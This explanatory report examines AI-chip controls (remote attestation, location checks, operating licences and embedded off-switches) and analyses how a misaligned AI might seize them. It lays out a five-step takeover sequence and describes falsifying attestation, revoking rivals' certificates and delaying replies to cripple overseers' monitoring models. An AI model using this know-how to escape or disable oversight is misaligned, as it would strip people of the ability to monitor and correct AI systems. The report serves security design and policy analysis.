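# How a misaligned AI could turn AI-chip controls against its rivals, and how to design against it

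## Chip-level controls and the fear that an AI could seize them

A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a feature of a chip, its built-in software or its enclosure that reports on or restricts the chip's use. Governments and researchers have proposed HEMs for AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. Some would let a regulator confirm a chip's identity and location. Others would let an authority shut a chip down remotely, even after it has passed to a new owner in another country.

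The ability to stop AI chips remotely gives whoever controls it considerable power, which a misaligned AI could seize. Such an AI pursues goals that its developers and society did not intend and would oppose. If it gained control, it might stop the hardware of competing AI projects and of people trying to oppose it, while keeping its own hardware running.

### Why regulators turned to chips

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model does well on its training data, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers do this on thousands of linked specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) adapted for data centres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year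 over the last decade. It gives more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as an example of the scale at which leading developers work. Running the finished model also takes chips, because each answer requires further computation. A project that loses its chips therefore cannot train its next model or run its current one.

In 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced was a high-end data-centre AI chip, according to O'Gara and colleagues. The supply of these chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia dominates their design, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch firm ASML builds machines that the factories cannot do without.

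Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why controlling chips appeals to governments. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold and an inspector can count. A large cluster also draws so much electricity that its owner has trouble hiding it. A few companies control the key steps of production, so a government needs only their cooperation to reach nearly every advanced chip.

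An AI that seized chip-level controls would have only limited power over other AI systems. Each year, better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, and some specialised models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly a hundredth of the computing power of GPT-4, according to figures that Sastry and colleagues cite. Stopping the big data-centre chips would hit the most capable systems hardest but leave many less capable ones running on ordinary hardware.

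The United States first controlled AI chips through trade law, restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightening the rules a year later. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines the weakness of this approach. Once a chip has left the country, neither its exporter nor the Commerce Department can reliably learn who holds it. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Since officials cannot tell a smuggler's chips from an honest buyer's, they apply the rules to everyone. CNAS proposed moving part of the enforcement into the chip itself, much as the iPhone's hardware blocks unauthorised applications.

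### Keys, signatures and firmware

The proposed controls all use public-key cryptography, which relies on a pair of very large numbers. The owner keeps one number, the signing key, secret and combines it with a message to compute a signature. The owner can share the other, the public key, with anyone. A person or a chip can use the public key to check that the matching signing key produced the signature for that exact message, but cannot use it to forge a new signature. Changing even one character of the message makes the check fail.

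Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, applies this to permission to compute. The manufacturer wires the public key permanently into the chip's circuits, and the authority that grants permission keeps the signing key elsewhere, so a thief who takes the chip apart finds no secret in it. To stop the owner from reusing an old permission, the chip generates a new random number, called a nonce, and accepts only a permission signed for that number. Because each nonce is 128 bits long, Petrie puts the chance of a repeat below one in a trillion trillion.

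Firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip, also relies on signatures. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how Nvidia fuses keys into the H100 during manufacture, and how the chip checks at start-up that its firmware has a valid signature. This check blocks an intruder's firmware, but it also lets whoever holds the firmware signing key change how a chip behaves long after its sale, if the signed update reaches the chip.

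A valid signature proves only that somebody used the right key, and that person may have been unauthorized or deceived. "Capturing" a control means gaining the power to issue, withhold or falsify what the control relies on. An AI could do this by breaking in, deceiving the key-holders, or receiving the authority from people who trust it.

### Four controls

Remote attestation is a signed statement that identifies a chip and the firmware it runs, so that a distant party can check both. According to CNAS, Google already uses a similar method to confirm that nobody has compromised its data-centre chips.

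Location verification determines the maximum distance a chip could be from a trusted server at a known location. The server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The check doesn't have to find the chip's exact location, since an official may only want to know that the chip is not in China.

An operating licence is a signed, limited permission without which the chip slows down or stops. The licence can expire on a set date or, in what CNAS calls offline licensing, after the chip has done a set amount of computation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, in which a guarded processor beside the AI chip enforces agreed rules. In this design, a time limit lets the authority revoke a licence by not renewing it.

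Engineers can build an off-switch that stops the chip either when it receives a kill command or when it fails to receive permission to keep running. The second type is called a dead-man design, and one example is an operating licence that halts the chip when it expires. Petrie chose this approach because an order to stop may never reach a chip that is offline and shielded in an unknown place.

Attestation and location checks only produce information, unless someone makes a lock depend on the result, as in the region-locking schemes Ansari describes. The fear that an AI could seize chip controls is mainly about licences and off-switches, which take computing power away.

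### Why a misaligned AI might reach for the switch

A misaligned AI, one that training has left with a goal its developers did not intend, need not be hostile to anyone. Whatever the goal, the AI will achieve less of it if people notice the fault and retrain the system, or switch it off and replace it with a better model. O'Gara and colleagues list among the risks of AI "rogue agents" that deliberately seek power in ways their developers never intended.

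Other AI systems would do much of the work of noticing a misaligned AI. The September 2026 Axios article *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes an OpenAI monitor that reads the written reasoning of AI agents and alerts staff when one appears to be doing something dangerous. Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI, though half of 40 simulated attacks escaped its monitoring in all ten trials. Large monitoring models need chips, as does any competing model that people might use to trace an intrusion, repair damaged software or replace the misaligned AI. Defenders would lose these tools if they lost the chips, which would give a misaligned AI an incentive to disable them, though this argument does not rest on a recorded case.

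A misaligned AI would also have an incentive not to shut down its rivals' chips. Stopping thousands of data centres would be very conspicuous, so an AI that benefits from staying unnoticed would immediately lose that advantage. The shutdown would help it only if the people opposing it could not restart their chips soon enough to respond.

The same switch is also a proposed defence against rogue AI. Axios calls the operating licence that CNAS put forward in 2024 the "proposed ultimate kill switch". If chips need valid authorisation to work, people can cut off a rogue system's computing power. This works only if the system cannot move to chips without the mechanism, so CNAS suggests that countries coordinate to put it on all cutting-edge AI chips. However, the more chips carry the mechanism, the more of them could be stopped by anyone or any AI that seized control of it.

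### A warning from electricity meters

Smart electricity meters raised the same problem earlier. Around 2010, energy companies in Europe and the United States were starting to install meters that a supplier could switch off remotely, mainly so that it could move customers who had not paid to a prepayment tariff without a court order and a home visit. *Who controls the off switch?* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2010) pointed out that an attacker could use the same feature to cut off power by sending one message to millions of homes, instead of having to damage power stations or transmission lines.

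In Anderson and Fuloria's worst case, an attacker takes over the central control point and orders every meter to cut off the electricity. The attacker then changes the meters' cryptographic keys, so the company's own orders to restore power no longer work. Electricians and householders have to bypass the meters by hand with jump leads. Some homes have no power for weeks, people die of cold or electrocution, and replacing the meters takes years. The attack is hypothetical, but the logic of the key change is hard to fault. If a device no longer accepts legitimate orders, its owner may have to replace it instead of switching it back on after a brief outage.

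They considered several remedies and found problems with some. If every meter recognised the keys of all six big British suppliers, customers of a company that lost its key could move to another. But a thief who stole the second company's key could use the same route to seize the first company's meters. One answer was to require two companies, or a company and the regulator, to act together, using equipment that limited transfers to a few thousand a day. They also discussed backup keys locked in a vault, and local overrides, such as a button that releases a small reserve of electricity. An emergency "on" switch for everybody would be unsuitable because criminals could use it to steal power.

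The same dilemma is harder to resolve for AI chips. A householder can bypass a meter with a length of cable, but Petrie's off-switch consists of thousands of separate circuits spread through the chip so that its owner cannot bypass them. An override would let an honest owner keep using the chips if the authority were captured, but it would also let a smuggler use them.

Sastry and colleagues, citing Anderson and Fuloria, extended the warning to AI. They describe remote enforcement, in which a chip with an expired or illegitimate licence slows down or stops, and warn that it brings new security risks, threats to privacy and the potential for abuse of power. In their view, "malicious actors or even misaligned autonomous AI systems" could turn a remote disabling mechanism against computing infrastructure, causing heavy financial losses and, in some scenarios, endangering human life. They suggest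 that such mechanisms may be justified only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

This fear has a published source, but that passage mentions a misaligned AI in only one sentence. It doesn't explain how the AI would obtain the keys or what would keep its own chips running.

Other writers on chip controls consider human adversaries. Petrie's main adversary is a secret private project with a budget of perhaps $1 billion, and his more ambitious threat model adds nation states. Both would try to unlock chips, but Petrie also requires that nobody be able to use the circuits to block legitimate work. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) warns that the US government could shut down users' computing clusters on its own authority. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*,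 warn that one bloc of countries might exploit deliberate flaws in a licence mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips. Ansari sorts adversaries into commercial actors, non-state groups and nation states.

This work on human attackers applies only partly to an AI. A stolen key works as well for an AI as for a person. But a large AI system needs chips to operate and a terrorist group does not, so anyone who argues that an AI could seize the controls has to explain how it would keep its own supply of chips.

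### The feared sequence as five claims

Anyone who holds that a misaligned AI could use chip controls to disable its rivals is committed to five separate claims.

1. The controls are widely installed. A captor can stop only chips that contain a control. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as still needing research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop enforcement mechanisms of this kind, plus four more years before enough chips carry them. Software-based location checks are closer to use.

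2. The controls can stop chips. A mechanism that merely reports will not do it; the chip must halt or become too slow to matter. One licensing scheme that Ansari describes would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its computing performance.

3. The AI can capture the controls. With a dead-man design, theft alone is not enough. Petrie notes that a thief with the signing keys could license any chip, but the legitimate authority would still hold the same keys and could go on licensing everybody else. To stop rivals, the AI would have to block or control that authority, or destroy every copy of the keys, which by Petrie's account would disable the chips permanently.

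4. The AI's own chips keep running. If every chip depends on the same licences, cutting them off stops the AI as well. It would need valid licences of its own, or enough hardware that lacks the control.

5. The others cannot recover in time. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, so that after a network failure people could deliver new ones by satellite or carry them in on storage devices. That helps when the keys are safe and only the connection has failed. How much time is enough depends on what the AI could do while its rivals were down.

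Chip controls would be worth capturing only if they could stop chips and were widespread. If the AI captured them but could not protect its own chips, or if its rivals restarted theirs within days, the result would be a very expensive outage but probably not a lasting advantage.

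## What attestation and location checks reveal

Remote attestation and location verification are closer to wide use than licences are. They cannot switch a chip off, but some companies already withhold data or models from chips that fail a check, so an AI that could falsify the results might stop some chips without controlling an off-switch.

### How a chip proves what it is

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs support remote attestation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of their security features, describes the procedure. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a different secret key into each GPU's hardware. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. A chain of five certificates connects the chip's keys to Nvidia's root certificate, so anyone who trusts the root can check each link.

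When the GPU starts, it measures its firmware by computing a hash, a short string of digits that changes if the firmware changes. It combines this measurement with the fused secret to derive a second pair of keys, the attestation keys. The chip then signs the public attestation key with its original identity key, which links the new pair to the chip's identity.

A verifier, a program acting for whoever wants to check the chip, sends the chip a nonce so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The chip replies with a report listing its measurements, signed with the attestation key.

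*EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system for running AI models on encrypted hardware, lists the verifier's checks in order. The verifier first examines the certificate chain and queries an Nvidia online service to find out whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes this service as a real-time check, which returns good, revoked or unknown. The verifier then reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, fetches Nvidia's signed reference values for those versions, and compares them with the chip's measurements. If everything matches, it treats the GPU as in an expected state.

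A pass therefore means the chip is genuine and runs Nvidia-approved firmware. It does not identify the chip's user, the model running on it or the country it is in.

Customers can leave verification to Nvidia. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, engineers at Intel and Nvidia, describe a remote attestation service that accepts a chip's report, checks it and returns a signed result. A customer who distrusts this arrangement can run a verifier locally, but according to Intel, whose own attestation service offers that option, the local verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. A captor who controlled those two sources could mislead every verifier that relied on them.

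### How a quick reply limits the distance

A location check uses the same cryptographic identity. A trusted server, called a landmark, times the chip's reply. The chip signs the reply, which shows that it came from that chip.

Light moves through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had on average 5 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip can be no more than 5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres away. In general:

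maximum distance in km = (round-trip time in ms ÷ 2) × 200

The chip is usually well inside the limit, because cables bend, routers add delay and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Brass and Aarne (2024) worked through two cases with measured delays. In both, a Japanese company has bought a chip and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the chip is in Tokyo, the one-way delay is 4.665 milliseconds, which puts it within 933 kilometres of Osaka and rules out China. If the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the delay is 24.24 milliseconds, which only puts it within 4,848 kilometres. The chip could then be in Japan or much of China, so the regulator has grounds to investigate but no proof of smuggling.

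*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that reply times can show that a chip is nearby, but not that it is far away. Whoever runs the chip can delay a reply, so a slow one is compatible with almost any location.

Honest owners' chips can also reply slowly, because internet traffic follows commercial routing agreements and often takes long detours. Brass and Aarne give average round-trip times of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. A regulator who treated every slow reply as a violation would accuse many honest owners.

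Choosing the speed limit also involves a trade-off. A determined smuggler could send signals by radio or laser link, which are faster than fibre. No signal could beat a limit set at the speed of light in empty space, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. But that limit would turn the 1,000 kilometres in the first example into 1,500, so more honest owners would be unable to prove that their chips were outside a forbidden country. After a moderate amount of experimentation with real delays, Brass and Aarne thought this might happen in more than half of cases, though better calibration could reduce the number.

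IAPS estimated that several dozen landmarks at most would be enough to check that chips are outside restricted countries. Most of the world needs only a few, but East Asia and Eastern Europe need more because so many legitimate data centres there are close to China or Russia. IAPS put the cost of setting up the system and maintaining it for several years at less than $1 million. That may be too low. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, published in September 2025, cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Even the higher figure is small compared with the price of the chips.

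*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates the method as novel but highly effective. The method's main limitation is that it cannot locate chips before they are deployed, since a chip in a crate or warehouse cannot respond to a landmark.

The method also fails if someone copies the chip's key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that a person with physical access might extract it. A smuggler could then place a device holding the key near the landmark and have it respond in place of a chip in another country. Tee and Happel suggest identifying the GPU by physical quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

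### What Nvidia already operates

Nvidia combines several of these functions in a service called Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. As Nvidia (2026) describes it, a customer installs a small open-source program, the agent, on its servers. The agent sends data on each GPU's power use, temperature, workload, faults, and driver and firmware versions to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the customer can see its whole inventory across data centres.

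An Nvidia official told reporters in December 2025 that the company's software could estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers, according to TRT World. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software agent only reads data and that the service adds cryptographic attestation on the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

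Fleet Intelligence was at first voluntary, so smugglers could simply not install it. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that computing providers in the region now had to enrol to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to new chips. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some non-US cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the tool. They will use it to show the US Commerce Department's auditors which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

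Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues gave roughly that number as an example of the scale at which a single leading developer works, so Fleet Intelligence probably still doesn't cover most of the world's AI chips. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not published a timetable for the new requirement or explained exactly how auditors will confirm locations.

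Nvidia also says that the software cannot disable a GPU or alter its behaviour remotely, Jacobs reported in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Customers install and manage the agent themselves and can inspect its code, which gives them some way to test that claim.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill by November. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that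 congressional leaders had agreed to keep the Act in the final version with minimal changes. Congress had not yet passed that version, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a full text of the measure to the House in June. Under that version the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The term is broader than it sounds, since a company could comply through:

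- periodic on-site audits or inventories;
- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, or another entity the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- timed location checks with a trusted landmark server; or
- some other method that the department accepts as reliable.

The department could keep a record of every covered chip, including its location and current end-user. It could also require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is outside a country of concern, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, and the text does not require any physical changes to the hardware.

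The Act would let officials locate chips but not disable them. Infobae, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, describes this as a limit of the system, because officials could learn that somebody had diverted a chip and still be unable to turn it off. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans a separate bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced chips.

Under the measure's June wording, nothing in the section directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip outside a permitted area. This leaves the department's powers under other laws unchanged. Supporters sometimes overstate the provision. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, for example, says that the measure "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The June text also orders yearly studies of stronger mechanisms,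 including methods of preventing unauthorised use.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could comply, though they never put it in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia now requires customers to use its own tracking tool, which makes it harder to argue that tracking is unworkable, at least where the customer cooperates.

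The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objected to an earlier version of the bill on the grounds that mandatory tracking could itself open new routes of attack. The later text directs the department to prioritize reducing that risk when it designs stronger mechanisms. But a government list of chip locations would be a target no matter how well the chips themselves were protected.

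### What a captor could learn and falsify

Published work on location checks focuses on threats from smugglers and hostile states. The records these checks produce would also be useful to a misaligned AI that broke into them.

A misaligned AI would first gain a map of its rivals' hardware. The Commerce Department's record would show who holds which chips abroad. Data like Fleet Intelligence's would show which clusters are busy and which run old firmware, which could help an intruder choose targets for a conventional cyberattack. The map would have a large gap because the Act exempts chips in the United States. It would also add little about the largest clusters, which are already hard to hide because of their electricity use. The AI would learn most about smaller and foreign projects that it might otherwise overlook.

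An AI could also falsify reports about its own chips. If it had acquired hardware illegally, it could make the chips appear to be somewhere else by using copied keys or taking over the landmarks. Brass and Aarne cite research in which an adversary who manipulated a third of the landmarks moved a chip's apparent location by about 700 kilometres. Controlling the attestation service would give the AI even more power, since it could then issue signed passes for anything.

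Physical inspection is a partial safeguard against this, but people have already tried to defeat it. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men had already shipped servers to China when they showed inspectors non-working replicas bearing the original serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant. An AI would need human helpers to stage anything similar. Remote video inspections would be easier for it to defeat, because an owner could feed the inspector synthetic footage, as Avellar and Grunewald also warn.

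False failures could harm rivals directly. An intruder who controlled a network route could slow a rival's replies until they no longer proved that its chips were outside China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that artificially slow replies produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, which could alert regulators to tampering. In this case, the regulator would begin by investigating the victim. Under the Chip Security Act, the rival would face questions and perhaps an inspection, but its chips would keep working.

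Tampering with attestation would let a captor target chips more precisely. Each GPU has its own certificate, so a captor who controlled Nvidia's revocation service could mark one company's chips as revoked and leave all others alone. The captor would have to know which certificates belong to which company, and a record of chips and their owners could help with this. Reference values are less selective. Nvidia publishes them for each firmware version, and its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists a status for each set, which can be "hold". A captor who withdrew one set would make every chip on that version fail attestation, including any of its own.

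Either attack would require Nvidia's signing keys or control of the services that use them, because verifiers check Nvidia's signatures on the answers. An intruder with only network access could still block the answers, and the result would then depend on whether the verifier treats a missing answer as a failure.

### When a failed check stops work

A chip with a revoked certificate still computes. Work stops only if some person or program refuses to go on without a pass.

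Confidential computing already makes the use of a machine depend on passing attestation. In this mode the hardware encrypts data and models while the chips work on them, so that even the owner of the servers cannot read them. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the keys for a session only after the attestation chain validates. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system in which a separate key service holds the key to each machine's disk. If attestation fails, the service withholds the key and the disk stays encrypted. Nvidia's driver records whether the machine has passed in a value called the ready-state. If the value is 0 after attestation, the driver fails to load, and according to Nvidia the operator can recover only by resetting the whole virtual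 machine, the simulated computer in which the customer's software runs.

Access to a model can depend on the same check. A developer that lets customers run its model on their own servers may encrypt it to prevent copying and give the key only to machines that pass. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, for example, requires operators to register a reference value for the approved software before the production key is available. If a machine wrongly failed the check, or the reference value were deleted, the customer would be unable to run the model even though its chips worked.

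Customers can require valid certificates themselves. A bank that rents GPUs may refuse to send its data to any chip without one, and a cloud provider whose chips all appeared to be revoked would lose that business until it resolved the problem. Licensing would make every chip that needs a licence depend on these checks too. Brass and Aarne mention region locking, which would disable a chip or restrict some of its capabilities if nobody could verify its location. Under that rule, slowing a rival's replies enough to prevent verification would disable or restrict its chips.

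Without such a rule, the rivals that a misaligned AI would most want to stop are the least exposed. A leading developer that trains its own model on its own chips does not need anybody else's key. It can turn off confidential computing or set its verifier to ignore the revocation, although it would then lose some protection against spies. Those who rent chips or use other companies' encrypted models cannot do this. They might include overseers who run a monitoring model supplied only in encrypted form, so an AI could still use false failures to weaken some of its oversight.

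The damage from a false failure also depends on when the check runs. If a system verifies its chips only at start-up, jobs already running have their keys and can continue until the next restart. A system that repeats the check during operation would detect a real intrusion sooner, but a false failure would also stop it sooner.

How long the stoppage lasted would depend on what the captor had changed. Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes data-centre hardware designs, distinguishes revoking a certificate from deactivating it. In its example, a firmware change gives the chip a different identity key, which deactivates the old certificate. The certificate becomes valid again if the owner restores the earlier firmware, whereas only the issuer can remedy a revocation. If the captor instead withdrew the reference values for a firmware version, the owner might be unable to go back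 to an earlier version that is still approved. Nvidia, for example, does not support returning from version 1.8.0 or later of its Hopper server firmware to 1.7.1 or earlier when customers use these security features. Owners of those machines might have to wait until Nvidia regained control of its list of reference values, or persuade the people who rely on the check to accept the chips without it.

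## How licences and off-switches make a chip stop

A developer that trains its own model on its own chips can usually ignore a failed attestation or location check, but not a missing operating licence, because the chip itself enforces the licence requirement.

### Permission to run or an order to stop

A chip that waits for a kill command keeps running if no message arrives, while a chip with a dead-man design stops once it has used up its current permission. A regulator trying to stop a smuggled chip should expect its messages not to get through, because the owner controls every cable that leads to the chip and can unplug the network or filter out a stop order. If the chip needs a licence to keep running, the owner would instead try hard to obtain one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore describes a licence that lapses as the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

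In a dead-man design, a failure of the licensing authority's computers eventually stops the chips of owners who have done nothing wrong. If the chips instead stopped only on a kill command, the same failure would leave them all working, because no command would be sent.

A stolen signing key would be more dangerous under a kill command, because the thief could stop every chip the order reached. Victims could protect themselves by disconnecting from the network. Under a dead-man design, the thief would still have to cut off a rival's licences, but disconnecting would leave the rival worse off.

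To use the four main published designs against its rivals, a misaligned AI would mostly have to cut off the permissions that keep the rivals' chips running, because none of the designs depends on a kill command.

### A licence added by firmware update

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version of offline licensing that manufacturers might add to existing chips. Each licence is a small file that a regulator signs. It contains one chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular steps in which a processor works. Petrie's sample licence allows a million billion cycles, which would last just under six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second.

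When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a stored licence and checks that:

- the identity number matches the chip;
- the licence number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used;
- the allowance is plausible, and not, for example, negative; and
- the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.

If the licence passes, the firmware records its number as used and loads the allowance into a meter, which counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for another licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message, and the chip does no computation until the owner supplies one. Switching the chip off forfeits the rest of the current licence.

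Petrie chose clock cycles because they closely track the time a chip spends working, and because the aim was to turn chips on or off, not to police particular tasks. Every AI chip can count its cycles. Many chips probably have several clocks, so the firmware could compare their readings to detect tampering.

The scheme needs a chip that runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer. It also needs rollback protection, which prevents the owner from reinstalling an older version that lacks the licence check, and permanent memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 describes signature checks and rollback protection. Since rollback protection requires such memory, Petrie inferred that the H100 already has everything the scheme needs.

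That inference doesn't show how much of the memory is free. There may be only tens or hundreds of spare bits, and the most secure way to record a used licence would permanently use up some of them. If a chip had 100 spare bits and used one per licence, it could accept a licence about every 18 days over a five-year life. If space is short, Petrie suggests making each licence last longer, but a smuggled chip would then run for longer before it stopped. A chip without suitable memory could instead send the regulator a fresh request containing random data each time it started.

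Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that it could be deployed within a year. In 2021, Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards, which was probably harder because the cards had to distinguish mining from other work. Governments could compel owners of chips already sold to install the update, or make installing it a condition of buying more chips. Attestation could then confirm that the older firmware no longer works.

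An off-switch could thus be added to chips that their owners bought without one. The manufacturer could also override the regulator. The regulator signs the licences, but the manufacturer signs the firmware that contains the regulator's public key, so a later update could replace that key. Petrie worries that a thief with the manufacturer's key could unlock chips, but the thief could also use it to authorise firmware that locks them.

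Owners might stockpile licences so that their chips would keep working if the regulator stopped issuing licences. Petrie treats this as evasion and suggests that regulators demand proof that an owner has used its old licences before issuing more. But if an AI had captured the regulator, a stockpile would let honest owners keep running their chips until the licences ran out.

### Slowing a chip to 1%

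Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, proposed a milder penalty in January 2024. In Ansari's summary of their report, a GPU whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its computing performance instead of stopping. A 100-day training run would then take about 27 years.

For training a leading model, slowing the chips this much has practically the same effect as stopping them. The difference may matter more to someone trying to keep a few defensive tools running, since 100,000 slowed chips would still have roughly the arithmetic capacity of 1,000 normal ones. Their owner might be able to run a small monitoring model while waiting for a new licence.

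The H100 has counters that track its arithmetic operations, instructions, memory use, power draw and traffic with other chips. Ansari says the RAND researchers suggested adapting such counters for governance, with extra circuitry to enforce the licence's maximum. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter a chip and the weakest against a determined opponent, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia built them for debugging. According to the RAND report, the H100's existing protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

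Companies already sell hardware whose functions depend on a licence. The RAND researchers compared their scheme to Intel On Demand, which keeps some of a processor's features locked until the customer pays for them. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, notes that Intel has sold products with functions it could enable or disable remotely, and compares chip licensing to digital rights management, the software locks that publishers put on films and games.

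Nvidia has a licensing system for software, including the software that divides one GPU among several virtual machines. The Nvidia License System documentation describes two kinds of licence server, one that runs in the cloud and one that customers can install in their own data centres. The second kind has no connection to Nvidia's licensing portal, so staff download licences from the portal and upload them to the server by hand. Operators of isolated AI clusters could receive permission to compute in much the same way.

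These products make the mechanics of chip licensing look fairly ordinary, but their locks can be much less reliable and secure. A customer who doesn't buy an optional Intel feature still has a working processor. If a licence for the whole chip fails, an honest customer loses nearly all the chip's value. Smugglers also have a strong reason to break such a licence. Rohlf expects opponents to invest far more in defeating chip licences than anyone has spent on breaking into iPhones.

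### Thousands of switches inside one chip

Rohlf argues that a secure design must make an attacker repeat the work of unlocking for every chip. Unlocking thousands of chips becomes very expensive if each needs its own laboratory work, but a single exploit could unlock them all cheaply if they share a software flaw.

Petrie's embedded off-switch is meant to impose that expense with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, scattered among the chip's ordinary circuits. Each block controls a simple function that the chip needs. For example, it might send a data packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. If the block stops doing this, the chip produces faulty results.

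Every block goes through the same cycle independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero. The block generates a nonce.
2. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks and sends them to the licensing authority, probably through the owner.
3. The authority signs a licence for each nonce and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against the public key in its circuitry and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to the allowance.
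5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the circuit it controls.

The blocks take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

The licensing authority would have much more to do. To calculate the chance of a repeated nonce, Petrie assumed a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. People could not review each one, so an automated system would have to sign them and be available all the time. It would be more exposed to an intruder than a key that officials take out of a vault twice a year.

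Random nonces also prevent owners from stockpiling licences, because nobody can sign for a number that a block has not yet generated. Restarting the chip resets every allowance to zero. If a data centre lost power while the authority was offline, its chips would therefore stay off until the authority recovered.

Petrie also describes a block without a random number generator. Its nonce combines the block's identity with a counter that advances each time the block uses a licence. For five years of daily licences, 2,000 bits of permanent memory would be enough. Because the nonces are predictable, the authority could in principle sign some licences in advance and give honest owners a reserve.

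The main design fixes the public key in the circuit, so a firmware update cannot replace it, as one could in the firmware scheme. But if the authority's signing key leaked, the authority could not switch existing chips to a new key.
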